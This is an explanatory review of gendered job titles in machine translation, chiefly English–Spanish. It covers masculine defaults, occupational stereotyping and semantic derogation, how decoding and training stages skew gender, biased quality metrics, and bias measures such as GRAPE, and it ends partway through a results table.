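# Gendered job titles and semantic derogation in machine translation

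## Gendered job titles and the choice a translation forces

Job titles are particularly difficult for machine translation software such as Google Translate, because languages differ in what a speaker must specify about a person. The English sentence "The teacher has arrived" doesn't specify whether the teacher is a man or a woman. A Spanish speaker normally has to choose between "el profesor" for a man and "la profesora" for a woman. Software translating the sentence into Spanish has to make the same choice, often without any indication of gender in the original.

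Researchers usually study how systems choose between gendered titles under the name "gender bias". In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a review of the field, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) count a system as biased if it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people in favour of others. An older line of work in linguistics concerns the titles themselves. In some pairs, such as "governor" and "governess", the feminine word names a humbler position than the masculine one. Evidence about which gender a system gives a teacher does not settle what the feminine word has come to mean, or vice versa.

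### Three types of language

Linguists sort languages by where gender appears in the grammar. Savoldi and colleagues use three groups and compare them using the sentence "He/She is a good friend".

Turkish is a genderless language, with no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she", so "O iyi bir arkadaş" can describe any friend. English is a notional gender language, which marks gender mainly in pronouns and in a few nouns such as "actress". "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" differ by one word. Spanish is a grammatical gender language, in which every noun has a gender, even the word for "table", and articles and adjectives agree with it. A male friend is "Él es un buen amigo" and a female friend is "Ella es una buena amiga", where every word but the verb changes. Similarly, a good teacher is "un buen profesor" or "una buena profesora". Spanish speakers often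 leave out the pronoun, but the article, adjective and noun in these examples still show the person's gender.

Because so many words mark gender, a translation can also contradict itself. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in English–Italian translation, includes an Italian sentence that describes the same "you" with a feminine adjective in one clause ("asciutta", dry) and a masculine one in the next ("bravo", good).

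Speakers of genderless languages can mention a person's gender, but they don't have to. Hungarian has "doktornő" for a woman doctor, and a Turkish speaker can add "kız" (girl) or "erkek" (man). Languages also don't divide neatly into three groups. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five. It places Dutch and Norwegian between Spanish and English, because they have grammatical gender but most of their nouns for people, including "teacher", have a single form. It also separates Basque, which has a few traces of gender, from Turkish, which has practically none. Translation becomes difficult when the target language requires more information about gender than the source gives, as when Hungarian "ő" has to become "he" or "she" in English, or when English "teacher" has to become a Spanish noun.

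### The Spanish words for "teacher"

A translator putting "teacher" into Spanish has to choose both a gender and one of three common nouns for the job. The choice of noun depends largely on the kind of school.

| Masculine | Feminine | Whom the word ordinarily names in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| el maestro | la maestra | a teacher in an infant or primary school |
| el profesor | la profesora | a teacher in a secondary school or university; more loosely, any member of a teaching staff |
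| el docente | la docente | a teacher at any level, often in official or professional writing |

Spanish law distinguishes between "maestro" and "profesor". Under Spain's education law of 2006, as amended and published in the BOE (the state's official gazette), "maestros" teach primary school and need a Maestro's degree or its equivalent to enter their branch of the civil service. Secondary teachers belong to a separate branch, the "profesores de enseñanza secundaria", and need a university degree plus postgraduate training in teaching. A recruitment notice in the BOE (2025) still uses that name. The same law also uses "profesores" more loosely for teaching staff of every kind.

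Everyday usage of "maestro" and "profesor" is less consistent. In *The lexical variation maestro-profesor*, Crespo Fernández (2022) found that official documents from infant and primary schools in the Spanish region of Castilla-La Mancha use "profesor" significantly more often than "maestro", although "maestro" is the teachers' legal title. Crespo Fernández interprets this as a euphemism that raises the standing of schoolteachers. In Mexico, "maestro" can also mean a university teacher, according to the online dictionary SpanishDict.

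Crespo Fernández describes a difference in prestige between "maestro" and "profesor", which are both masculine nouns. If one system writes "maestra" and another writes "profesor", their translations differ in both gender and the kind of school implied. Isolating the effect of the feminine form therefore requires comparing "maestra" with "maestro", or "profesora" with "profesor".

### Masculine generics and epicene nouns

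Spanish speakers also use masculine forms for people who are not all men. Under this convention, called the masculine generic, "los profesores" can mean a staff of men and women, and "un profesor" can mean any teacher. The Real Academia Española (2020), which publishes the standard Spanish grammar and dictionary, defended the convention in a report on the wording of the Spanish Constitution. It argued that the masculine is the unmarked form, which speakers use when they are not distinguishing between men and women. Article 27 of the Constitution gives "los profesores" a part in running publicly funded schools, and on the academy's account the phrase includes the women who teach there.

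The academy admits exceptions, including the job title "los enfermeros", the masculine plural for nurses, which rarely includes women because women have traditionally done most of the nursing. The meaning of a singular noun depends on context. In the Constitution, "el presidente del Gobierno" refers to the office, whoever holds it, but the same kind of phrase can also refer to a particular man.

It is disputed whether readers understand the masculine as its defenders intend. Mendívil Giró (2020), in *El masculino inclusivo en español*, argues from the grammar that masculine nouns for people, with some exceptions, carry no information about sex. Gygax and colleagues describe experiments in French in which participants had trouble accepting that a person described as, for example, a sister belonged to a group of "musiciens", the masculine plural for musicians, even when explicitly asked to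 read the masculine as generic. These positions are not entirely opposed, since a noun can be neutral in the grammar and still bring men to mind. But a writer and a reader can then understand the same noun differently. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022), in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, point out that one person may write "profesores" for a mixed group while another, used to the double form "profesores y profesoras", pictures only men. Official Spanish texts use both forms. The education law assigns primary school to "maestros", and BOE's *Real Decreto 1594/2011, de 4 de noviembre* (2011), restating the same article, assigns it to "maestras y maestros".

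An epicene noun, such as "docente", avoids part of the problem by having one form for people of any gender. Spanish grammarians define the term more narrowly. The short guide *El género en español* (2016) keeps it for nouns like "víctima", whose article never changes, so a man is still "una víctima". It puts nouns like "pianista", whose article does change ("el pianista", "la pianista"), in a separate class of nouns with common gender. "Docente" belongs in that second class. Savoldi and colleagues use the wider sense of "epicene", which covers both classes.

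The Spanish noun "docente" (teacher) does not show gender, but the articles and adjectives used with it often do, so a tired teacher is still "el docente está cansado" or "la docente está cansada". Gender is left unstated only when no other word in the sentence shows it. "Es docente" can mean "he is a teacher" or "she is a teacher", because Spanish speakers can omit the pronoun and do not need an article before the job. It is a gender-neutral translation, one that does not state a gender the source left open. Readers may still assume one. Savoldi and colleagues cite research on Danish, where "dommer" (judge) has a single form but speakers tend to refer to judges in general as "han" (he).

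### When the source leaves gender open and when it states it

A source sentence is gender-ambiguous when it does not indicate whether the person is a man or a woman, as in "I am a nurse." Rescigno and colleagues give two Italian versions, "Io sono un'infermiera" for a woman and "Io sono un infermiere" for a man, and either is correct if the translator knows nothing about the speaker. Their guidelines label each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and treat most proper names as ambiguous because a name alone is unreliable evidence of gender. Human translators face the same uncertainty. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in "Rebecca", but translators into five grammatical gender languages had to make the character a man or a woman, as Savoldi and colleagues recount.

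Other source sentences make the person's gender clear. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the natural reading of "her" is the doctor, so "el doctor" is wrong in Spanish. Sometimes the mistake is visible in the translation alone. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada cite a test in which "That nurse is a funny man" became "Esa enfermera es un tipo gracioso", which refers to the nurse first as a woman and then as a man. The translation should match the person's gender, which the noun's ending alone doesn't always show. Some Spanish women call themselves "médico", the masculine noun for a doctor, and "la médico" correctly describes a woman.

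A single sentence can expose an error of this kind, but bias in the treatment of ambiguous sources shows up only across many sentences, because each translation is permissible on its own. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a French example, in which systems translate "you are beautiful" as the feminine "tu es belle" and "you are smart" as the masculine "tu es intelligent". Both translations are correct, but together they associate beauty with women and intelligence with men.

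The apparent size of such a pattern depends on how a researcher interprets the masculine generic. Rescigno and colleagues count every overextended masculine as masculine, never as neutral. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada warn against reading all output that way, because systems learn from texts that mix older and newer conventions, and a researcher who assumes the newer one may blame the software unfairly. Their warning applies most strongly to plurals and to remarks about teachers in general. It applies much less to "My teacher called me yesterday", because a Spanish reader who sees "Mi profesor me llamó ayer" will take the teacher to be a man.

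### The two kinds of system

Whether the source states a gender also depends on how much of it the software reads, which differs between two kinds of system. A neural machine translation system is a neural network that developers train specifically to translate, using large collections of sentences paired with human translations. It writes the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing on the source sentence and on what it has already written. Developers usually shuffle the pairs, as Ondoño-Soler and Forcada explain, and the finished system then handles each sentence alone, so it cannot use a "she" in the next sentence. A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, and translates when a user asks it to. The user can give it the whole document, or add that the teacher is a woman. This gives the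 model more evidence, though the model may not use it.

### Masculine default, occupational stereotyping and semantic derogation

Discussions of gendered job titles often run together three things that need separate evidence.

Masculine default is a system's tendency to use masculine forms regardless of the job, when nothing in the source calls for them. Savoldi and colleagues report that when the historian of science Londa Schiebinger ran an interview she had given through a commercial translation system, it repeatedly referred to her as "he", although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman.

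Occupational stereotyping means assigning gender according to whether a job is seen as men's or women's work. Users of online translators noticed it when engineers came out masculine and nurses feminine. A masculine engineer is weak evidence of stereotyping, since a system that defaults to the masculine would produce the same word. The Spanish translation of "nurse" is more informative, because a uniform masculine default gives "enfermero" and stereotyping gives "enfermera". A system may also do some of each, using masculine forms for most jobs and feminine ones for a handful. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) criticizes standard evaluations because they check whether the gender markings in the output match the source but cannot show whether the model relied on context or on a stereotype.

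Semantic derogation is the process by which the feminine word in a pair acquires a lower-status, negative or sexual meaning that the masculine word does not. Savoldi and colleagues, who take the term from a 1975 work by Schulz, give the French pair "couturier", a fashion designer, and "couturière", a seamstress. Determining how regular this process is across a whole vocabulary requires studying the history of words, and counting a translation system's masculine and feminine outputs cannot show it.

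If a system translates "She is a fashion designer" into French using "couturière", it gets the gender right but the profession wrong, while "couturier" keeps the profession but loses the feminine form. In Spanish, calling a woman who lectures at a university a "maestra" demotes her to a primary school teacher, but calling a male lecturer a "maestro" does the same to him. The demotion comes from choosing the wrong noun, which is stereotyping if the system does it mainly for women.

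## How a translation system arrives at one gendered form

A neural translation system determines the gender of a Spanish job title in the same calculation that produces every other word in the translation. It has no separate step for working out whether a teacher is a man or a woman, and several parts of the calculation can make one form more likely.

### From the source sentence to the printed noun

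To translate "The teacher has arrived" into Spanish, the software first splits the sentence into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. In a dedicated translation system, a component called the encoder then revises these lists so that each one also reflects the surrounding words. It uses attention, which gives every token a weight and blends in more information from the tokens with higher weights. If the sentence also contains "she", the numbers for "teacher" can change to reflect that. A second component, the decoder, writes the Spanish. General language models also use attention, but they usually have only a decoder, which handles the English and the Spanish as one continuous text.

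At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Here the first word will almost certainly be "el" or "la", because Spanish needs an article in this position. In ordinary Spanish text "la" comes before "profesora" or "maestra" and hardly ever before "profesor", so once the decoder has written "la", a masculine noun is very unlikely to come next. The article therefore settles the gender before the system produces any word for the job.

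Which word shows a person's gender depends on the sentence. In "Mi profesora ha llegado" (my teacher has arrived), "mi" has the same form for both genders, so the noun shows it. With an epicene noun such as "docente", the article shows it instead. Because the article is often the first word to show gender, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, a study of English–Italian translation, includes it when examining how a model produces a job title.

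### How a moderate skew becomes a total one

The system then turns the probabilities into a translation through a procedure called decoding. The simplest version, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the masculine form a probability of 0.7 whenever the source mentions a teacher of unknown gender. (This number and the others in the table are invented.) With that same probability, always picking the most likely form yields 100 masculine titles over 100 such sentences, while sampling yields about 70.

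| Job | Invented probability of the masculine | Masculine titles in 100 sentences, likeliest form | Masculine titles in 100 sentences, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.9 | 100 | about 90 |
| teacher | 0.7 | 100 | about 70 |
| nurse | 0.2 | 0 | about 20 |

Always picking the most likely form exaggerates feminine preferences as well as masculine ones. Across all three jobs, the masculine share rises only from 60% to 67%, but the system now uses the masculine form for every engineer and teacher and the feminine form for every nurse. An overall count of masculine forms would hide most of this change.

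Dedicated translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities. It can choose a different gender from the one the more probable article would give. In another example with invented numbers, "el" has a probability of 0.55 and "la" 0.45. After "el", the model divides its probability evenly between "profesor" and "maestro", so each masculine phrase ends up with 0.275. After "la", it gives "maestra" 0.9, for a total of 0.405. Greedy decoding outputs a masculine title, while beam search outputs "la maestra". But beam search still gives the same translation every time for the same sentence, so it too can always output a gender that the model only moderately prefers.

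Savoldi and colleagues cite evidence that beam search, unlike sampling, favours the more frequent pronouns, which are usually masculine. The evidence comes from *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which tested translation from German into English. Where the human translation had "she", sampling reproduced it 35% of the time and beam search only 4%. Beam search gives better translations overall, so the researchers equalized quality by stopping the beam-search model's training after a third of one pass through the data. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because so little training could itself have hurt the model's handling of less common words.

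Their fully trained models provide cleaner evidence. Beam search again pushed English output towards masculine pronouns, but it pushed German output towards "sie", the word for "she". "Sie" also means "they" and the polite "you", which makes it more common in German text than "er" (he). So beam search favours the more frequent form, which is often but not always the masculine.

Sampling would be a poor general solution. Roberts and colleagues found that search improved their fully trained model by 14 points on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. With sampling, a system could also refer to the same teacher as a man in one sentence and a woman in the next.

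When a translation system chooses one gendered form, the other often remains among its lower-ranked candidates. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) had an English–Spanish system list 20 candidate translations for each sentence in WinoMT, a test set in which a pronoun reveals a worker's gender. The top candidate had the right gender 46.4% of the time. When the researchers used the known gender to choose from the same list, accuracy rose to 63.5%. They also had the system score alternatives to its first translation, replacing "el" with "la" and "médico" with "médica" in every combination, which brought accuracy to 66.3%. About a third of the titles were still wrong, so ranking was only part of the problem.

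### Where the skew comes from

Much of the research on what causes the skew dates from 2018 to 2021. It helps explain the mechanisms, but its error rates are for older systems.

The gendered form a translation system chooses depends partly on whose words are in its training text. Developers have long trained systems on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates and their translations. Women spoke 32–33% of its sentences across ten language pairs, according to the original count in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019). Savoldi and colleagues put the share at 30%. This imbalance matters most when speakers describe themselves, because "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" in French if a man says it and "je suis heureuse" if a woman does. A system trained on these debates used "heureux" for one woman, but it also made the opposite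 mistake, calling a male vice-president "vice-présidente".

Counting speakers by gender doesn't show how often they mention men and women. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) counted those mentions in Spanish text. It found about four references to men for every reference to women in Europarl, which contains parliamentary proceedings, and a higher ratio, between five and six to one, in a collection of news articles.

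Writers also mention gender unevenly. Savoldi and colleagues cite a search of English text that found 155 phrases such as "lady doctor" and "woman doctor", but only 14 of "male doctor". Presumably writers thought "doctor" alone would suggest a man. Adding more women speakers to the training text would not necessarily change this habit, and Savoldi and colleagues warn that balancing the number of speakers does not guarantee fairer translations.

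A translation system's design can add to any skew in its training data. Savoldi and colleagues describe research in which words that were rare in the training text became even rarer in the translations, which could affect feminine job titles. They also report that multilingual systems in which all the languages share one encoder and decoder preserve less information about gender than those with separate components for each language, and that this works against feminine forms.

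Speeding up a translation system can increase its gender errors. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with sentences that make the gender clear, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" When they combined several common shortcuts, including fewer decoder layers and less precise numbers inside the network, the English–Spanish system became more than five times faster and its BLEU score fell only from 33.2 to 31.1. But in stereotypically male jobs, the share of titles with the correct gender fell from 41.7% to 29.5% for women and from 88.2% to 82.3% for men.

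A single shortcut, replacing part of the decoder's attention with a simple average, could do much of this damage while lowering BLEU by only 0.3 points. Accuracy on titles for women in stereotypically male jobs dropped to 33.6%. A developer who checked only BLEU would have thought the change worthwhile. Switching from beam search to greedy decoding, by contrast, barely changed the Spanish results. This fits the arithmetic above, since both methods look for a likely translation instead of sampling one.

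### Measuring prior bias and the use of context

A translation system may choose the correct gendered title based on context or on a stereotype. For example, a system that always translates "the librarian" into Italian as the feminine "la bibliotecaria" will be correct when the source text refers to the librarian as "she".

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, separated these possibilities with pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, an analyst consults the librarian "because she knows a lot about books" or "because he knows a lot about books". The pair counts as correct only if the system writes "la bibliotecaria" in the first sentence and "il bibliotecario" in the second. They call the share of correct pairs minimal pair accuracy. A system that gave each job a fixed gender would score zero, and one that chose a gender at random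 for each sentence would score about 25%.

The 2025 study tested three dedicated encoder-decoder translation systems. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, the 2026 follow-up, tested three decoder-only language models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first, Llama 2, is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translated sentence pairs. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and suitable responses, in this case mostly for translation tasks.

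The follow-up also introduced a direct measure of prior bias, the gender a model defaults to for a job without any cue from the context. The researchers replaced "he" and "she" in the test sentences with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They counted how many of the Italian titles were masculine, leaving out those whose gender their software could not detect.

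| Model | Correct titles for men | Correct titles for women | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

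OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase all scored below chance on minimal pairs. They usually gave a job the same gender whichever pronoun appeared. The newer design was not generally better, since mBART, an older and smaller system, slightly outscored TowerInstruct.

The pairs that the dedicated systems got right mostly involved jobs associated with women (82% for OPUS-MT and 62% for mBART). TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men. The pronoun "he" often led the systems to translate "librarian" in the masculine, but "she" never led any of the three to translate "mechanic" as the feminine "la meccanica".

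Further training on translations barely changed Llama 2's prior bias. Instruction tuning cut the masculine share by about ten percentage points and tripled minimal pair accuracy. It also more than doubled the share of correct titles for women, but titles for men became less accurate. Three quarters of the titles were still masculine when the source had "they".

The source leaves the gender open, so a masculine share of 75% or 85% is not an error rate. The share is also an average over many jobs, so it cannot separate a masculine default from occupational stereotyping. The study covers only English–Italian translation, and its models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Its comparison of successive versions of one model is good evidence that the tuning made the difference, but the researchers could not tell which part of the tuning was responsible.

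They also examined the models' attention weights. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads. For the dedicated systems, the 2025 study measured how much weight the encoder gave to the pronoun when it updated the numbers representing the job title. A sentence had about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word about 0.08. In OPUS-MT, a single head near the start of the encoder gave the pronoun much more than this, while NLLB-200 and mBART had several such heads in later layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads concentrated their attention on "she" and "her", while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more scattered.

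One explanation is that a model with a masculine default needs strong evidence only when it departs from that default. Manna and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern, because they examined only pairs that the systems had translated correctly, and in most of these the feminine pronoun went with a job already associated with women.

The follow-up measured attention in the three language models as they wrote the Italian title. One attention head's weight on the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models wrote the title of the other person in the sentence, the weight stayed at 0.04 or below, so the head was not simply responding to any pronoun. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, whose translations were no better on gender than Llama 2's. The model seems to have become better at connecting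 the pronoun with the job before this had any effect on the title it wrote. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the heads to see whether the translations changed.

### Gender across the stages of training

Instruction tuning is one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training, or pretraining. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares the pretrained version of one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with versions from each of the three later training stages. In those stages, developers train the model first on example instructions and responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

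The researchers asked each version for short English stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts stated the person's job and education but not their gender. The researchers collected 9,600 stories and used another language model to classify each character as a man or a woman. In a separate set of stories where the prompt did state the gender, the classification matched it 90.5% of the time.

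Every later stage made women more common. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the pretrained model made half the characters in an occupation women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share to about 76%. A starting share of 10% would rise to about 26%.

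The differences between occupations were much larger. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Later training therefore made female characters more common across occupations but did not remove the stereotypes. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women were more common in the models' output than in the US workforce.

Later training moves models in the same direction in these results as in the Italian ones, but the starting points differ. Llama 2 and its successors used mostly masculine titles, while OLMo 3 favoured female characters. The tasks also differ, since a story needs a particular character, whereas an Italian title can be a masculine generic. OLMo 3's female teachers in English stories are therefore weak evidence about whether it would write "profesora" in Spanish.

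The study also weakens the idea that a model simply reproduces the proportions in its training text. In the examples used in the first of the later stages, words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues concluded that neither pattern could explain the shift towards female characters.

The connection with the data looks closer for pretraining. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examined an earlier OLMo model and its training text, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents, looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, and compared these associations with the model's output. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the pretrained model amplified the associations in the text, and instruction tuning reduced the disparities somewhat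 but did not remove the stereotypes.

Some differences in how a model writes about men and women remain even when the prompt states the person's gender. Gadhia and colleagues found that, with gender stated, training after pretraining made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage of this training, and after the other two stages they were not measurably more varied than the pretrained model's.

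### Quality scores that favour one gender

Developers cannot pay people to judge every translation, so they often use quality estimation metrics. These programs, usually neural networks, score a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a human translation for reference. Developers use the scores to filter training text, to choose among candidate translations and to train systems. A metric that scores "el profesor" higher than "la profesora" for a teacher of unknown gender could introduce a skew toward the masculine form at any of these points.

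*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test for this preference. The test starts with English texts that mention a worker without revealing their gender, along with Turkish and Finnish versions. A language model translated these texts into 11 languages with grammatical gender, producing a masculine and a feminine version of each. One Spanish pair begins "El Profesor dio una conferencia" and "La Profesora dio una conferencia" (the professor gave a lecture), and the rest of the sentence is identical. The test has 8,771 such pairs for each of 33 combinations of source and target language. A second language model checked a tenth of the material and judged that 97.6% of the Spanish pairs in that sample differed only in gender.

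Since the source gives no gender, both versions deserve the same score. All ten metrics in the study scored the two versions differently, and the differences were statistically significant in every language. To compare metrics that use different scales, the researchers divided the average gap between the two versions by the range of each metric's scores, which gave results from 3.1% to 104.3%. A result above 100% should be impossible, because an average gap cannot exceed the full range of the individual scores, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to which metrics react most strongly to gender.

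On this measure, Spanish had one of the smaller gaps, averaging 11.8% for translations from English, compared with 25.4% for Arabic and 26.1% for Icelandic. The Icelandic figure may be inflated because at least one pair distinguishes the professors by adding the equivalents of "Mr" and "Mrs", which is more than a change of grammatical gender.

These figures show the size of the gap but not which version scored higher, so the researchers also looked at individual occupations. The metrics favoured the masculine form most strongly for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and the feminine form for jobs such as fashion model, childcare worker and midwife. Even the tenth-strongest masculine preference, at 15.4%, was about twice the strongest feminine one, at 7.2%. The metrics thus combine occupational stereotyping with a general preference for masculine forms.

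An earlier study found a similar preference in professional human translations. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio et al., 2024) tested 11 metrics and found that most gave higher scores to masculine versions when the source left the gender open. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, especially in Spanish. Such a metric could discourage a system from using neutral wording. A small gap between masculine and feminine scores can still be a bad sign. One language model showed little preference largely because it gave both versions the same score, even when the context made only one of them correct.

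Zaranis and colleagues also found that, on English–Italian text, filtering with a typical quality threshold kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones. If a collection started with equal numbers of each, the feminine share would fall to about 46% after filtering. This change is modest, but it would add to any imbalance already in the text.

The researchers then used two metrics to choose among 50 candidate translations from TowerInstruct. Both improved the overall quality. With the more biased metric, the gap between masculine and feminine forms grew from 45.7 to 46.8 on the researchers' scale, and with the fairer one it shrank to 43.5. Most of the gap was already in the system's ordinary output. The researchers did not train a new system on the filtered text, so it is unclear how much a biased metric would add to the gap over repeated rounds of training.

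## Masculine default and stereotyping when gender is left open

Google Translate translated an English sentence about six people entering a bar into Greek with a male doctor, chief executive and plumber and a female nurse, secretary and cleaner. The English doesn't indicate anyone's gender, so none of the six choices is a mistake, but choosing each gender by coin toss would produce this combination only about once in 64 attempts. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) use the example in *Assumed Identities* to argue that researchers have to judge such choices across many translations, where a system that keeps giving the same job the same gender has a measurable preference.

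Rescigno and colleagues counted masculine and feminine forms in English–Italian translations by mBART and TowerLLM, the family that includes TowerInstruct. Both used masculine forms far more often than feminine ones for people whose gender was not stated. The count is better read as a measure of prior bias, because an ambiguous source has no gender cues. Rescigno and colleagues suggest instead that the models make too little use of cues in the English.

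### Early tests with genderless languages

The first large counts used translation into English, where the pronoun shows which gender the system chose. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into sentences such as "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese and Basque, and translated them into English with Google Translate. On average, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. The feminine share was 4.2% for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 23.3% for jobs in healthcare.

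Prates and colleagues considered the objection that the software might only be reflecting a labour market with few women in many of these jobs. They replied that women made up an average of 35.9% of US workers in the same occupations, about three times the 11.8% share of feminine pronouns in the translations. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 11.8% is a share of all translations, including neutral ones. Among translations that used "he" or "she", the feminine share was 16.6%, still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

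The average also hides large differences between languages. None of the translations from Japanese had a feminine pronoun, while 34.3% of those from Hungarian did, close to the US labour figure. Some of the feminine pronouns in the Hungarian translations may have been correct, since the word for nurse in the researchers' own Hungarian example, "ápolónő", ends in "nő" (woman).

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, removed titles of that kind and ran 742 others through Google Translate from Hungarian into English. Google Translate used "he" for 79% and "she" for 21%. Farkas and Németh argue that an uneven split may only reflect society, although some earlier work had treated 50:50 as the ideal. They define bias as an exaggeration of the existing segregation between men's and women's jobs.

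Their method takes into account that Google Translate gives one answer per sentence. If 60% of the people in a job are women, a system that always writes "she" fails to represent the other 40%, and gets 40 error points. No system with a fixed answer can do better, so 40 is the optimal error, E_o. A system that always writes "he" has an error, E_t, of 60. The bias score is

B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

which here is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. A system that always follows the majority scores zero. Google Translate wrote "he" for statisticians, 73% of whom are women in Hungary, and scored 1.7.

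Farkas and Németh made the comparison with the Hungarian census, US labour statistics and a survey that asked 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine they considered each of 100 jobs.

| Reference | Jobs given the wrong pronoun | "He" for jobs that should have "she" | "She" for jobs that should have "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
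| Hungarian survey, 100 jobs | 20% | about 50% | 4.5% |

The errors ran mostly in one direction whichever reference was used, which would not happen if the translations simply mirrored the labour market. The translations were also closer to people's perceptions of jobs than to the actual shares of men and women in them. For the 100 jobs in the survey, the error measured against the census was 30%, so the gap is a little smaller than the table suggests. Only a fifth of the respondents said they had based their answers on the numbers of men and women in a job. Most had thought of the personality or physical abilities they associated with it.

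### How GRAPE works

The Hungarian score treats a system as fixed on one pronoun per job. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues wanted a measure for systems whose choice can vary from text to text, and introduced GRAPE, short for Gender Ratio Probabilities. For either gender, p is the share of a system's gendered translations that use that gender, and p_ref is the share a researcher has chosen as the reference:

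GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

Suppose 70% of the people in a profession are women, and a system uses the feminine in 40% of its translations and the masculine in the rest. A researcher can compare that 40% with the share of women in the profession or with an equal split.

| Reference | GRAPE for the feminine | GRAPE for the masculine |
|---|---|---|
| 70% women, 30% men | (0.40 − 0.70) / 0.70 = −0.43 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.30 = +1.00 |
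| 50% women, 50% men | (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.20 | (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = +0.20 |

In the top row the feminine is 30 percentage points too rare and the masculine 30 points too common. The two scores differ in size because GRAPE divides the feminine gap by 70 and the masculine gap by 30. A masculine score of +1.00 means the system uses the masculine at twice the reference rate. When the reference is an equal split, GRAPE divides both gaps by 50, so the scores are always equal and opposite. Measured against an equal split, Llama 2's prior bias in English–Italian translation corresponds to a masculine score of +0.71, and TowerInstruct's to +0.50.

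The lowest possible score is −1, for a gender the system never uses. The highest depends on the reference. The masculine score can reach at most +1 in a job where men hold 50% of the posts, but up to +19 where they hold 5%. Large scores therefore occur mainly in jobs with a very uneven workforce, and a ranking by GRAPE partly reflects that imbalance.

### English into French and Greek

To apply the measure, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built GAMBIT, a set of 9,805 short English texts that each mention a worker without revealing the worker's gender. GAMBIT, the predecessor of the GAMBIT+ test of quality metrics, covers all 436 occupations in the most detailed level of the International Standard Classification of Occupations, with about 22 texts for each. The researchers first searched 250,000 real texts, but these covered only 43 of the occupations, so they used a language model,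 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the texts. Specialists in gender studies, sociology and social policy then discarded unsuitable ones.

Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. Four are dedicated translation systems (Google Translate, M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB-200), and two are language models that were asked to translate (Claude 3.5 and EuroLLM-1.7B). The table shows the share of gendered translations that were masculine, calculated from the GRAPE scores. Its last three columns cover the occupations that American respondents in a 1975 study rated as masculine, neutral or feminine.

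| System | All jobs, Greek | All jobs, French | "Masculine" jobs, French | "Neutral" jobs, French | "Feminine" jobs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
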